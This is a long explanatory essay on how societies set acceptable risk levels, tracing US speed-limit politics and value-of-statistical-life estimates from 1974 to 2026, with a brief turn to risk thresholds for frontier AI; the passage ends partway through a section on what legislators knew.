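# How societies settle acceptable risk levels, and what that implies for AI

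## What "acceptable risk" means and how it is measured

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a person or society takes on without requiring further reduction. Driving, flying, medicine and electricity all carry some chance of death, which nobody can eliminate without giving up the activity. Every society therefore decides, openly or not, how many deaths it will accept in return for the benefits. Legislatures and regulators make most of these decisions. Economists, engineers and philosophers have proposed methods for making them well, and people's own behavior gives a further clue to the risks they will accept. Road safety is a useful example because governments count the deaths every year and often change the rules. Societies now face the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), which has a much shorter record.

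### A speed limit in Iowa

On 1 July 2026 the US state of Iowa raised the default speed limit on its rural highways from 55 to 60 miles per hour (mph). The change mostly affects two-lane roads, and the limit on interstate motorways stays at 70. In March, while the state's House of Representatives was considering the bill, Josie Wagler of the Iowa Department of Public Safety told a panel of legislators that the increase would lead to an estimated 20 or so more deaths a year. The estimate came from a study of 25 years of speed limits, which linked each 5 mph increase to an 8% rise in death rates (Hanson, 2026, *Bill would raise highway 'default' speed limit from 55 to 60*). The House later passed the bill by 76 votes to 16.

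Twenty deaths a year is probably too high. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, modelled deaths per mile driven in each state from 1993 to 2017, allowing for unemployment, the share of young drivers and seat belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's highest limit was associated with 8.5% more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways, but only 2.8% more on other roads, which are the kind Iowa changed. Iowa had about 260 road deaths in 2025, so 2.8% comes to about 7 a year, and the study's confidence interval of 0.9% to 4.7% gives a range of 2 to 12. Applying the study to Iowa is a stretch, because it tracked the highest limit anywhere in a state, which did not change in Iowa, and left out the effect of raising limits on the slower roads themselves. Seven a year is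 therefore a rough guess that could be off by several deaths in either direction.

Several state officials and agencies helped decide that those deaths were acceptable, but there was no vote on that question, and none of them had to say how many deaths the saved time was worth. The official cost estimate, the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *SF 378*, put the law's cost at $825,000, all of it for road signs. It left out deaths because estimates of this kind cover public budgets. Wagler's department was registered as undecided on the bill. Representative Ann Meyer, who voted for it in committee, called that vote "pretty non-controversial" in The Messenger's *Iowa House OKs speed limit boost* (2026). Governor Kim Reynolds, who signed it, said in Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa's higher speed limit starts July 1* (2026) that people were excited because "it's going to be legal to drive what they've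 been driving".

### Risk to one person and risk to many

Safety engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity (Habli, 2025, *On the Meaning of AI Safety*). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes risk from hazard in its decisions. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm in a thing, and risk as the chance that the hazard will hurt someone in a stated way. A slow tractor on a two-lane road is a hazard at any speed limit, but a higher limit makes a crash more likely, because faster drivers need more distance to stop, and more severe, because they hit harder.

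Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected number of deaths, which is convenient but doesn't show whether people would die separately or all at once. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Its expected toll is one death a year, the same as that of a stretch of road where one driver dies every year. Hardly anyone would regard the two as equivalent, so regulators measure two quantities.

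Individual risk is the chance that one person, with some stated exposure, dies from the hazard in a given period. Iowa has about 3.2 million people, so 260 road deaths a year put the average resident's annual risk at about 1 in 12,000. Seven extra deaths a year would add about 1 in 460,000. The average understates the risk to some people, such as a farmer who drives a tractor along the highway every day. For that reason, HSE (2025), in its guidance on how far to reduce risk, considers the risk to hypothetical people who are most at risk.

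Societal risk is the risk of many deaths in a single event. The same guidance cites the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed about 30 people. The crash led to a public inquiry, raised doubts about both the rail industry and its regulator, and used a good deal of HSE's money and staff. By contrast, Iowa's 260 road deaths in 2025 happened in separate crashes over the year, and that was the state's safest year on the roads in a century. HSE uses a wider term, societal concern, for the public and political consequences of such a disaster. Of the two, it considers only societal risk when it judges whether a particular site has done enough, but it takes societal concern into account when it writes the rules.

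### Acceptable and tolerable

A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. An acceptable risk carries no such condition, though people often use the two words interchangeably. HSE uses this distinction to sort risks into three bands, as unacceptable whatever the benefit, tolerable, or broadly acceptable. It adds that a society can tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to without reservation. The framework dates from 2001 and grew out of earlier work on nuclear power. Nuclear and aviation regulators put numbers on the bands. HSE (2025) is moving the text to new web pages but does not intend to change its principles.

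By this test the risk on American roads is mostly tolerable. Iowa banned the use of handheld phones at the wheel shortly before it raised its speed limit, which suggests that it still wanted to reduce road deaths. Missouri fits the definition of tolerable risk even more closely. A 2026 law there raised the maximum speed limit on rural interstates and freeways from 70 to 75 mph and let the state's transport department decide where the higher limit should apply. The department considered crash history, terrain, truck traffic and road design, and ruled out Interstate 70 until a rebuilding programme ends, after which it will reconsider. In October it chose eight stretches, about 325 miles in all, for the higher limit.

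The department has not said how much added risk would be too much. Bracy's *Missouri Bill could raise speed limit on rural interstates and freeways* quotes an email from its spokesperson at the start of the year, which said the state should expect more deaths and serious injuries at 75 mph. By October, its director was describing roads where traffic could move faster "without sacrificing safety", in the announcement that MSC News ran as *Missouri interstate speed limit increases*. Choosing the safest stretches may narrow the gap between those two statements but is unlikely to close it.

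### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with minutes or dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the money that a group would give up for a small cut in risk, divided by the number of deaths that the cut should prevent. Take 100,000 people, each facing a 1-in-100,000 chance of death from some hazard, and suppose each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million. On average the measure prevents one death among them, so the VSL is $10 million. The same figure comes from one person's side of the bargain:

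$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{payment per person}}{\text{cut in each person's risk}} = \frac{\$100}{1/100{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

Economists usually estimate the payment from what people do, for instance from the extra wages workers get in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the figure the department's analysts use. The figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes.

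The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) is misleading. The payments in the example are for tiny changes in risk, spread over people who do not know which of them would have died. Nobody sold a life for $10 million. Someone facing certain death might pay everything they own to escape it, and might not accept it for any sum, but neither fact bears on the VSL. The calculation feels wrong once the victim is a particular person. Iowa Public Radio's *Speed limits on some highways would increase under bill* (2026) quotes Representative Austin Baeth, an opponent of the Iowa bill, speaking of "a kid who won't make it to his graduation". Baeth was describing one of Wagler's 20 deaths as a particular person instead of as part of a total.

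The Iowa law's cost estimate put no dollar value on deaths, but the value of a statistical life (VSL) provides one. Seven deaths a year at $14.2 million each come to about $99 million, or $31 per resident. Whether the law is worth that depends on what residents get in return and on who is judging.

### Four ways of settling a level

One way to measure acceptable risk is to infer it from behaviour, which gives revealed risk tolerance. Governor Reynolds argued that Iowans already drove at 60, so they must have thought the time saved was worth the danger. This inference has weaknesses. Farmer notes that drivers tend to overestimate how much time they save by driving faster (going from 65 to 70 mph saves at most 6.6 minutes over 100 miles). A driver who speeds also chooses the risk for passengers and people in oncoming cars. And behaviour can change with the rule it is supposed to justify. During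 the Missouri debate, Representative David Tyson Smith predicted that a limit of 75 would have people driving at 80 or 85, according to Kaminski's *Missouri lawmakers say proposed speed limit increase reflects reality on rural interstates*.

Stated risk tolerance is the level of risk people say they accept when asked. Bracy asked two local drivers about the Missouri proposal. Both believed that people already drive about five over the limit, but Teresa Bowman concluded that the state should leave it at 70, while Jarrett Hargrave thought 75 would be fine if everyone drove safely. Two drivers are not a survey, but they show that people who agree about how others drive can still disagree about the limit. Wording also matters. People may answer a question about arriving sooner differently from one about seven more deaths, even though both concern the same law.

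A third approach, ethical analysis, derives the acceptable level of risk from stated moral principles. Cost-benefit analysis applies one kind of principle, which is to add up gains and losses in money, including lives, and choose the option with the largest net gain. In a crude version for Iowa, driving 100 miles takes 100 minutes at 60 mph instead of 109 at 55 mph. If an hour of a traveller's time is worth, say, $20, the time saved offsets the law's $31 of risk once the average resident travels about 1,000 miles a year on the affected roads at the new speed. With Wagler's figure of 20 deaths instead of 7, the distance rises to about 2,900 miles. This calculation leaves out injuries and fuel, and it assumes that traffic speeds up by 5 mph. If drivers were already going 60, the law saves less time and probably causes fewer deaths.

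Even if that sum comes out well, someone who believes it is wrong to endanger one person for the convenience of others can still reject the law. The farmer on the tractor bears more of the added danger than most people and gets little of the time saved, and the total does not show how the danger and the time are distributed.

Another method is political bargaining, in which parties with different interests settle the level through votes, lobbying, concessions and trades. In Missourinet's *Missouri lawmaker wants to put the pedal down on rural highway speeds* (2026), Senator Jamie Burger, who sponsored the Missouri bill, said he had considered 79 mph but settled for 75, since "it's one bite of the apple at a time". The House then attached other measures, including an end to most vehicle safety inspections. Governor Mike Kehoe and several lawmakers objected to that part, according to New Country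 102.9's *Missouri speed limit could increase on rural interstates*, and the legislature removed it. Supporters also pointed out that neighbouring states already allowed 75. None of this involved estimating how many deaths the time saved would justify. Congress had also bargained over rural interstates in 1987, when it let states raise the limit on them to 65.

So a single stretch of highway can have four different acceptable levels of risk, depending on how acceptability is measured. Drivers' behavior shows what risk they accept for themselves, mostly without knowing the odds. In a survey, they also answer as citizens and may want other people to slow down. Cost-benefit analysis values everyone's risk at the same price, while a legislature gives most weight to people who participate and have votes to trade. Habli asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. An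 older HSE research report, *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, describes "society" as diverse groups whose concerns commonly conflict.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the governments that oversee them also have to settle how much risk of serious harm to allow in return for the benefits. Some have already adopted thresholds. Iowa's legislators had decades of crash records to consult when they considered another 5 mph. Habli argues that analysts have much less to work with when a model is meant for almost any use, because they cannot easily say how likely a harm is without knowing what people will use the model for. Much of the worry is also about societal risk, a catastrophe that kills many people at once, and there is no yearly count of such deaths from which to estimate the effect of allowing more risk.

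## Political bargaining over US speed limits

Iowa could raise its speed limit in 2026 because Congress had returned that power to the states in 1995. For the previous 21 years, federal law had capped every state's limit. Congress imposed the cap to save fuel and kept it to save lives, then loosened it in one highway bill and repealed it in another. It never said how many deaths faster travel was worth, although a panel it commissioned came close to working that out.

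### A fuel measure becomes a safety law

States had set their own speed limits since Connecticut adopted the first in 1901, except during the Second World War, when a national limit of 35 mph applied. By the early 1970s, Connecticut and New Jersey had maximum limits of 60 mph while Montana had no fixed limit, according to Albalate's *Social Preferences and Transport Policy* (2009). In October 1973, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on countries that had sided with Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and American petrol stations ran short of fuel. On 2 January 1974, President Richard Nixon signed the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act, which set a national maximum of 55 mph. Nixon estimated that it could save nearly 200,000 barrels of fuel a day, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

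Several western states objected that speed limits were their business, so Congress relied on money, denying federal approval for highway projects in any state with a limit above 55 mph. Nevada's Highway Board adopted the 55 mph limit by resolution. In 1975, a witness named Bastian told a Nevada legislative committee that state law let the board do whatever was necessary to protect federal aid. But he wanted legislators to pass a proper law because the state already faced two lawsuits.

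The 55 mph limit was due to expire in June 1975. By then the embargo was over, but road deaths had dropped from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, and safety experts gave the limit most of the credit. So Congress passed a bill in December 1974 that removed the expiry date, and the limit became permanent the following month. Segal (1987), a Congressional Research Service briefing, also reports a more careful estimate from 1984, when a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the limit had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in its first year, between a third and just over half of the fall. Less driving during the shortage explains some of the rest. Congress therefore acted on an inflated figure, though saving 3,000 lives a year would also have been a strong argument for the limit.

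The fuel argument faded as supplies recovered. The same panel estimated that the limit saved 167,000 barrels a day, less than 2% of the fuel that American road traffic used. From 1975 on, defenders of the limit argued mainly that it saved lives.

### A popular law that most drivers broke

Federal law required at least half of a state's drivers to obey the limit, and a state that fell short could lose up to 10% of its federal highway funds. Some surveys found 75% of motorists speeding. States reportedly met the target by measuring speeds on steep uphill stretches, or by parking police cars in plain view next to the measuring equipment. A driver caught at 65 mph paid $100 in Ohio but $5 in Montana or Nevada. With a $5 fine, a state could keep its federal money while showing drivers that it largely tolerated speeding.

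Few states lost money for missing the target. Two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, sued the federal transport department in November 1986 for failing to punish states that missed it. Two months later, the department decided to withhold $510,000 from Arizona, 1% of its annual highway funds, making it the first state to be penalized.

Most Americans nevertheless said they liked the law. In a 1986 Gallup poll, 66% favoured the 55 mph limit and 32% opposed it, but only 17% said they obeyed it all the time, and another 54% said they obeyed it most of the time. People may have wanted the limit mainly for other drivers, or they may have seen it as a way to restrain the worst speeders and thought that going a few miles an hour over did no harm. Politicians on both sides could claim public support, because most people favoured the limit but few always obeyed it.

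### One year of driving for one year of life

Congress had asked for the Academy's study in 1982. The panel estimated that by 1983 the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year, fewer than at first because enforcement had slackened and roads and cars had improved. The limit also added about a billion hours a year to the time Americans spent on the road. For every 350,000 of those hours, it saved one life and prevented one serious injury. Since 350,000 hours is about 40 years, and the average person killed in a crash lost about 41 years of life, the panel concluded that the limit required about one extra year of driving for each year of life saved.

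This comparison makes the limit look worse than it was. Drivers are still alive during the extra time on the road, so a year of it is a much smaller loss than a year of life. On that reasoning, the 55 mph limit was worthwhile on most roads, and the panel recommended keeping it on almost all of them.

The panel split over rural interstates. They carried 19% of the traffic on roads with a 55 mph limit, and because they were already safe, saving a life there took about four times as much extra travel time as elsewhere. Segal reports that the panel left the choice to Congress because it considered the choice a matter of political judgment, not science. I think that was fair, since no measurement can establish how many hours a life is worth. But an analyst who accepts some value for a life can still work out which speed limit it implies, and Congress did not ask for that analysis.

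### The 1987 compromise

Members of Congress from western states pressed hardest for a higher limit. They argued that 55 mph made no sense on empty roads that ran straight for hundreds of miles. Truckers wanted to save time, and repealing the limit was among the first demands of their strike in January 1983. Western members sponsored all but one of the eight speed limit bills in the Congress of 1985–86, and none got past a committee. Supporters therefore tried to amend the highway authorization bill, which Congress needed to pass to keep construction money flowing to the states.

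In September 1986 the Senate voted 56 to 36 to let states post 65 mph on rural interstates, after rejecting a version that covered all rural highways. The House had already voted against a similar amendment, but its negotiators then offered to let a state post 65 mph if it showed that 85% of drivers obeyed the new limit, that deaths on those roads had not risen and that 65% of people wore seat belts. The state would also have to outlaw radar detectors, which warned speeding drivers of police. These conditions came close to treating faster roads as a tolerable risk instead of an acceptable one. The Senate's negotiators reportedly refused, and Congress adjourned without passing a highway bill.

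The new Congress had to act quickly in 1987 to avoid an interruption in funding. The Senate backed the 65 mph amendment again, by 65 to 33, and after another deadlock the leaders put the question to a separate vote in each house. This time the House agreed, by 217 to 206. President Ronald Reagan supported the higher limit but vetoed the bill because he thought it spent too much on highways. Congress overrode the veto with 67 votes in the Senate, the minimum needed, and so enacted the whole highway bill, including the new speed limit. The speed limit change had nearly failed because of a dispute about construction spending.

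Years of open speeding, cheaper petrol and the need for a highway bill seem to explain the 1987 reform better than the change in the leadership and party make-up of Congress that Albalate links to it. Democrats controlled the House throughout, and after they won back the Senate in the 1986 elections, it supported the amendment by a wider margin than the Republican Senate had. Within two years 41 states had changed their limits, though several eastern states kept 55 mph.

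### Repeal in 1995

Party control mattered much more the second time. Republicans won both houses in 1994, for the first time since 1952, and began returning powers to the states. A Senate committee wrote the repeal into the bill that designated the National Highway System and released federal money for roads. On 20 June 1995, opponents of repeal tried on the Senate floor to save part of the limit, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record's *National Highway System Designation Act* (1995).

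Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat from New Jersey, led the opponents of repeal. He cited a federal estimate that repeal would kill another 4,750 people a year and cost $15 billion. The estimate was based on deaths on other 55 mph roads rising by 30%, as they had on rural interstates after 1987. Lautenberg's supporters included police chiefs, emergency doctors and public health groups. The insurers State Farm and GEICO also wrote in support, and GEICO pointed out that more crashes would mean higher premiums. The American Trucking Associations, which represented trucking companies, wrote in support too, because the 55 limit saved fuel and lives and reduced wear on equipment. Independent truckers, who had their own association, wanted the limit gone. Lautenberg also cited a poll in which only 31% of respondents favoured letting states go above 65 on interstates and freeways, though the poll was run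 by a campaign group that shared his view.

The bill's supporters mostly declined to argue about deaths. Lauch Faircloth of North Carolina insisted that "this is not a bill to raise the speed limit", since it only let each state choose. Don Nickles, a Republican from Oklahoma, did discuss them. He said a national limit of 20 mph might save 30,000 of the 40,000 people who died on the roads each year, and asked, "At what expense? What loss of freedom?" Lautenberg wondered whether Nickles could say that from a platform in Oklahoma where a young person had died on the highway.

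Nickles was right that every speed limit accepts some deaths, including the 55 mph limit Lautenberg was defending. But that argument would justify any limit, and Lautenberg's reply would rule out all but very low ones. Neither senator explained why 55, 65 or 75 mph struck the right balance. Nickles ended by saying that people at community meetings in Oklahoma wanted the state to decide.

Lautenberg had already given up on restoring the old law, which could not pass. The amendment he wrote with Ohio Republican Mike DeWine would have kept federal limits on the signs but let states decide whether to enforce them. The Senate rejected it 65 to 35. Earlier that day, it had voted 51 to 49 to keep a national limit for trucks and buses, but the final law dropped that limit too.

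Albalate treats the 65–35 vote as the vote on repeal and counts 51 Republicans and 14 Democrats in favour. The roll call shows 50 and 15, because DeWine voted to keep the limits and Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat, voted against them. Either way, more than nine in ten Republicans and about a third of Democrats voted against the federal limits. Albalate argues that the senators who broke with their party were mostly following their states, and notes that many of the Democrats came from thinly populated states such as Montana, Nevada and New Mexico. This explanation seems partly right, but five of the 15 Democrats represented Hawaii, Massachusetts, Vermont or Wisconsin, which all still had limits of 65 or lower in 2009. It fits the four Republican dissenters better. Three came from Rhode Island, Oregon and Ohio, which stayed at 65, and the fourth came from Virginia, which did not go higher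 until 2006.

Safety campaigners picketed the White House on 28 November 1995, the day President Bill Clinton signed the bill repealing the national speed limit. One of them, Bill Bronrott, called it the first highway bill that would "kill more Americans than it will save", according to CNS Maryland (1995). In *Statement on Signing the National Highway System Designation Act of 1995*, Clinton (1995) said he was "deeply disturbed" by the repeal and that the old law had without question saved lives. But the bill also immediately released more than $5 billion for transport projects and required states to adopt the strict drink-driving rule for under-21s that he had asked for. Congress had used highway money in 1974 to make states accept a lower limit, and in 1995 highway money helped persuade a president to sign a repeal that he believed would lead to more deaths.

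### What the states did next

The repeal took effect on 8 December 1995. Arizona, Nevada and Wyoming moved to 75 mph the same day, and some western and plains states had already passed laws to raise their limits as soon as the federal cap ended. Thirty-three states had limits of 70 mph or higher on some roads by 2009.

Albalate compared the states with limits above 65 mph with those that stayed at 65 or below. The first group averaged 31 inhabitants per square kilometre, against 140 in the second, and their residents each drove nearly twice as many private miles. Their roads were already more dangerous in 1994–95, before the repeal could have had any effect, with 1.98 deaths per 100 million miles driven against 1.43 elsewhere. Albalate takes this as a sign that these states cared more about mobility than about safety.

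The death rates alone don't establish that states with higher speed limits value lives less. Rural states tend to have more miles of narrow two-way road and longer journeys to hospital, which increase deaths at any speed limit. They also have more to gain from driving faster, so a legislature in such a state could value a life as highly as one in New Jersey and still choose a 75 mph limit for its interstates. The rates do show that states raised their limits despite bad safety records.

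Two of the study's other results suggest that states' preferences about speed limits were only weakly stable. After three decades, 21 of the 50 states were back at the limit they had before 1974. But most states choose among three or four round numbers, so chance alone would have returned about 16 states to their old limits if those limits were spread over the numbers roughly as the 2009 limits were. The correlation between old and new limits was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the old limits account for only about a fifth of the variation in the new ones.

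The correlation between a state's limit and the average of its neighbours' limits was much stronger, at 0.76. States may have copied their neighbours, but neighbouring states also often have similar landscapes and traffic, which could lead them to set similar limits without copying.

To separate explanations like these, economists use regression, which estimates how far each factor goes along with the outcome while holding the others constant. *Speed limit laws in America* (Albalate and Bel, 2012) was the first such analysis of what determined state limits and how states responded to the repeal. It included measures of mobility, geography and politics. The main factors included political ideology and geography, which the paper treats as reflecting how much people need to drive and what they prefer. Limits also spread between states in the same region and over time. An earlier version with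 the same title (Albalate, 2010) had named geography alone as the main factor. It also found that Republican constituencies tended towards higher limits and that poor road safety did not prevent high limits.

### Local preferences or party control

These results support two readings. In one, each state has a fairly stable view of how much danger faster travel is worth, and the 1974 law overrode those views until they prevailed again. In the other, speed limits depend on which lobbies are better organised and which party is in power.

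The evidence doesn't fit the second reading's claim about lobbying well. In 1995 the insurers, the big trucking companies, the police chiefs and the doctors were all on the losing side. Their most dedicated opponent was the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group founded in 1982 to repeal the 55 mph limit. Its president took credit for the 1987 law, but did so in a recruitment drive, which was a reason to exaggerate. The group did lobby persistently, but it probably also benefited from the fact that drivers were already ignoring the limit.

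Party control explains the changes better, at least their timing. Republicans brought about the full repeal within a year of taking Congress, and almost all Republican senators supported it. However, the 1987 change passed when Democrats controlled Congress. Ideology also overlaps with preferences about speed limits, because states where many people want to be left alone on the highway tend to elect Republicans.

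My best guess is that the two readings explain different decisions. Party control in Washington largely determined when the federal limit ended, while local geography and attitudes largely determined what each state did afterwards. The national polls fit this division. Most Americans favoured the 55 mph limit in the 1980s, and Congress removed it anyway, but most people in Montana could still have wanted something else. Albalate concludes that states should set their own limits because they are closer to their residents' values. That is reasonable if the people at risk are the state's voters, but less so on an interstate, where many drivers come from elsewhere.

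The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made an explicitly ethical argument, calling higher limits an assault on the sanctity of human life. Albalate finds that Nader's Green Party had little influence on the outcome because it had almost no seats in Congress.

### The bargaining in 2026

Supporters of the 2026 increases used arguments that had worked before. Governor Reynolds pointed to how fast Iowans already drove, as opponents of the 55 mph limit had done in the 1980s. Missouri's supporters cited neighbouring states' limits, so copying was part of their stated reasoning. Governor Kehoe signed Missouri's law, Senate Bill 1408, on 13 July as one of a batch of bills (Shiner 2026, *‘Rural speed limit’ increase, trucker English proficiency, 5-year registration option*). Road safety groups had warned of more crashes (Patton 2026, *Some Missouri highways could see speed limits bumped up*), but they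 lost, as their predecessors had in 1995.

Arizona may go further. The Arizona Legislature's *Maximum speed limit on interstate highways outside urbanized areas* sets a basic limit of 65 mph on rural interstates and lets the state's transport director raise it to 75. In December 2026 Representative Nick Kupper, a Republican, proposed a two-year trial with no posted limit on part of Interstate 8 between Casa Grande and Yuma, Fischer (2026) reported in *Bill would remove speed limits on stretch of Arizona highway*. Kupper thinks drivers might slow down and have fewer collisions without a limit, according to Chenoweth (2026) in *Bill would see how drivers on a rural highway behave*.

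That would be surprising. Kupper's bill a year earlier was based on the more familiar argument that people would get there sooner. It covered the same road and would have let car drivers exceed 80 mph by day in designated rural areas while holding trucks to 80, according to the truckers' magazine Land Line. The drive of about 150 miles between the two cities takes two hours at 75 mph and an hour and 40 minutes at 90.

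Kupper said that Interstate 8 was the safest interstate in Arizona per mile driven. In KAWC's *Arizona state Rep. Kupper bill would impact speed limits on rural roads* (2025), Kupper promised that "it's over" if the state's transport director found that the experiment had made the road more dangerous. This resembles the condition that House negotiators demanded in 1986, but it is hard to apply to a single road. If the stretch normally has 10 deaths a year, it would have about 20 over two years, and chance alone would often move that total by four or five in either direction. A 20% increase, or four extra deaths, would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

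The same state is tightening control over its worst speeders. *'Super Speeders' law will enable motorists to avoid license suspension* (Thorington, 2026) describes a law passed in 2026 that lets habitual offenders keep their licence if they agree to a temporary device that limits their car's speed. Virginia, Washington state and the District of Columbia had already adopted speed-limiter laws for dangerous drivers. Limiters win support more easily than lower speed limits because ordinary voters don't expect to get one. They also avoid the choice Congress faced in the 1980s between punishing most drivers and tolerating a law that most drivers broke.

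### Lowering a limit

Saving fuel, the original reason for the 55 mph limit, became an argument for lower limits again in 2026. During that year's oil shock the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries had founded in 1974 after the embargo, advised governments to lower speed limits. Iowa and Missouri raised theirs in the same year. US politicians had tried to revive the fuel argument before. In 2006 Hillary Clinton endorsed a return to 55 but admitted that it would be too unpopular to impose nationwide. Two years later Senator John Warner of Virginia, one of the Republicans who had voted to keep the limits in 1995, asked the Department of Energy to work out the best national limit. Neither effort produced a law. The 1974 limit had passed while drivers were queueing for petrol, and 73% of Americans supported it that year.

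In September 2023, without a crisis to prompt it, the Welsh government cut the default speed limit on residential and other built-up streets from 30 to 20 mph, mainly to reduce injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. Ministers went ahead even though the government's own cost-benefit analysis had estimated a net cost of about £4.5 billion over 30 years, largely because of longer journeys. Nearly 470,000 people signed a petition to reverse the change, in a country of about 3.1 million. The petition is a poor guide to average opinion, since people who liked the new limit had no reason to sign, but it does show how strongly opponents felt.

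Police recorded about a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads in the first year. Every driver noticed the slower trip, but the people who avoided injury could not know it. In 2024 a new transport minister kept the default at 20 but invited councils to restore 30 on roads where it made more sense. This was much the same compromise that Congress reached in 1987, but it took less than a year instead of 13.

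## Revealed risk tolerance in speed limit increases

Congress and the states have been raising speed limits since 1987 without saying how many saved hours would justify one death. Economists have tried to infer that figure by estimating the hours saved and the extra deaths from the increases, then dividing the hours by the deaths. The best-known attempt suggests that states accepted one more death for about $1.5 million worth of drivers' time, far less than the value the federal government now places on a life. Whether Americans really value safety that little depends on what legislators knew and whose lives they had in mind.

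### Starr's proposal

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in the journal *Science* that governments could infer acceptable risk from the historical record. The method assumes that national accident records show a consistent pattern in the deaths people tolerate from technology, and that the preferences behind the pattern last long enough to guide decisions about new technology. For example, Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used the figure as a yardstick for nuclear plants.

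Starr plotted deaths against benefits for a range of activities and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people will take eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Driving had spread as it became safer, until its risk was slightly below the risk of dying from disease. Starr thought this level probably reflected a real judgment by society.

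Starr's numbers did not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that the lines for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed. The ratio between them therefore depends on where one measures it, and is 1 at the crossing point. The involuntary line had only four points. Starr had not valued the benefit of one of them, natural hazards, so its position was arbitrary. He valued the benefit of another, electricity, at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would vanish without it, while utility sales would give at most $100. Americans' real incomes had risen about fourfold while car travel rose sevenfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford to.

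Otway and Cohen still thought people accept more risk when they choose it and have some control over it, but they doubted that anyone could put a number on the difference. They also pointed out that accident records reflect the actual risk, while people decide based on the risk they perceive, often with poor information. That objection applies to speed limits too. But speed limits have one advantage over Starr's comparison of cars with power stations, because the same kind of road sometimes has two different limits in the same years.

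### One death for 125,000 hours

The 1987 law let states raise the speed limit from 55 to 65 mph on rural interstates, but not on urban interstates or other rural highways. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, treated this as a natural experiment, in which an outside change affects some cases but not similar ones. They had usable data for 21 of the states that raised the limit and for the seven that kept it at 55.

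In the raw data from 1982 to 1993, speeds and deaths are almost uncorrelated, as Ashenfelter and Greenstone explained in a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004). Drivers slow down in dangerous conditions, such as snow or roadworks, and speed up when conditions are good. Simply comparing fast roads with slow ones would therefore have been misleading, so the economists used only the variation in speed that came from the new law. They compared rural interstates with two kinds of road that kept the 55 mph limit, urban interstates and rural arterials (main highways outside the interstate system), and with all three kinds of road in the seven states that didn't change their limits. Worse winters or safer cars everywhere would affect the comparison roads too, so the remaining difference would be the effect of the limit.

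Average speeds rose by only about 2.5 mph, or 4%, when the limit rose by 10 mph, presumably because so many drivers were already breaking the old limit. Deaths per mile rose by roughly 35%.

The division takes a few steps. Before the change, the rural interstates in the states that later raised their limits had 5,187 deaths for 6.122 billion hours of driving. The statistical estimates imply that each 1% rise in deaths came with a cut in travel time of 0.099% to 0.113%, depending on which comparison roads they include. Take the midpoint, 0.106%. One per cent of the deaths is about 52, and 0.106% of the hours is about 6.5 million, so

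$$\frac{6.5\text{ million hours saved}}{52\text{ extra deaths}} \approx 125{,}000 \text{ hours per death}$$

The average wage in those states was $12.33 an hour in 1997 dollars. Valuing the saved time at that wage gives

$$125{,}000 \times \$12.33 \approx \$1.54 \text{ million per death}$$

The sampling error is about a third of this, so the data are consistent with anything from about $0.5 million to $2.5 million.

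### Why the figure is a ceiling

A state that accepted one more death in exchange for $1.54 million worth of saved travel time might have settled for less time, but would have refused if it valued a statistical life at more than $1.54 million. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the states that raised their speed limits. The seven states that kept their lower limits, all in the Northeast, presumably valued a life at more than the time they would have saved.

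In an earlier version of the paper, *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2002), Ashenfelter and Greenstone also tried to estimate the VSL itself, based on whether each state adopted the higher limit. Most of the estimates were below $1.54 million, as expected, but they were too imprecise to show how far below.

We can learn little from any single state's estimate. The 21 estimates range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance could account for the whole spread. The link between deaths and time saved was statistically significant only in Colorado, Iowa and South Dakota. The weighted average of all 21 estimates is $1.14 million. Journals tend to publish only significant results, and if they had done so here, the average would have been $2.31 million. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that the same bias inflates other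 estimates of the VSL, including those based on wages for dangerous jobs.

The US Department of Transportation had no standard VSL in 1987. In 1993 it adopted one of $2.5 million, or about $2.8 million in 1997 dollars. The states' ceiling was a little over half that, but the 125,000 hours behind it are vehicle-hours. At about 1.7 people per vehicle, the time saved was worth $2.6 million per death, nearly the official value. Counting only deaths and time, the states had roughly broken even by the federal value.

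The comparison looks much worse today because the official value has risen so much. In *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2008) raised its figure from $3.0 million to $5.8 million, saying that recent scholarship had left the old one "seriously out of date". The department now uses $14.2 million, while the states' ceiling in 2025 prices is about $3.1 million, or $5.2 million with passengers. This gap has opened since 1993 more because economists and officials changed their estimates than because of anything drivers or legislators did.

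### What legislators knew

The ceiling is evidence of values only if the people who set the limits understood the trade-off. Ashenfelter and Greenstone argue that they did, because the National Academy of Sciences panel's 1984 report on the 55 mph limit had circulated widely.

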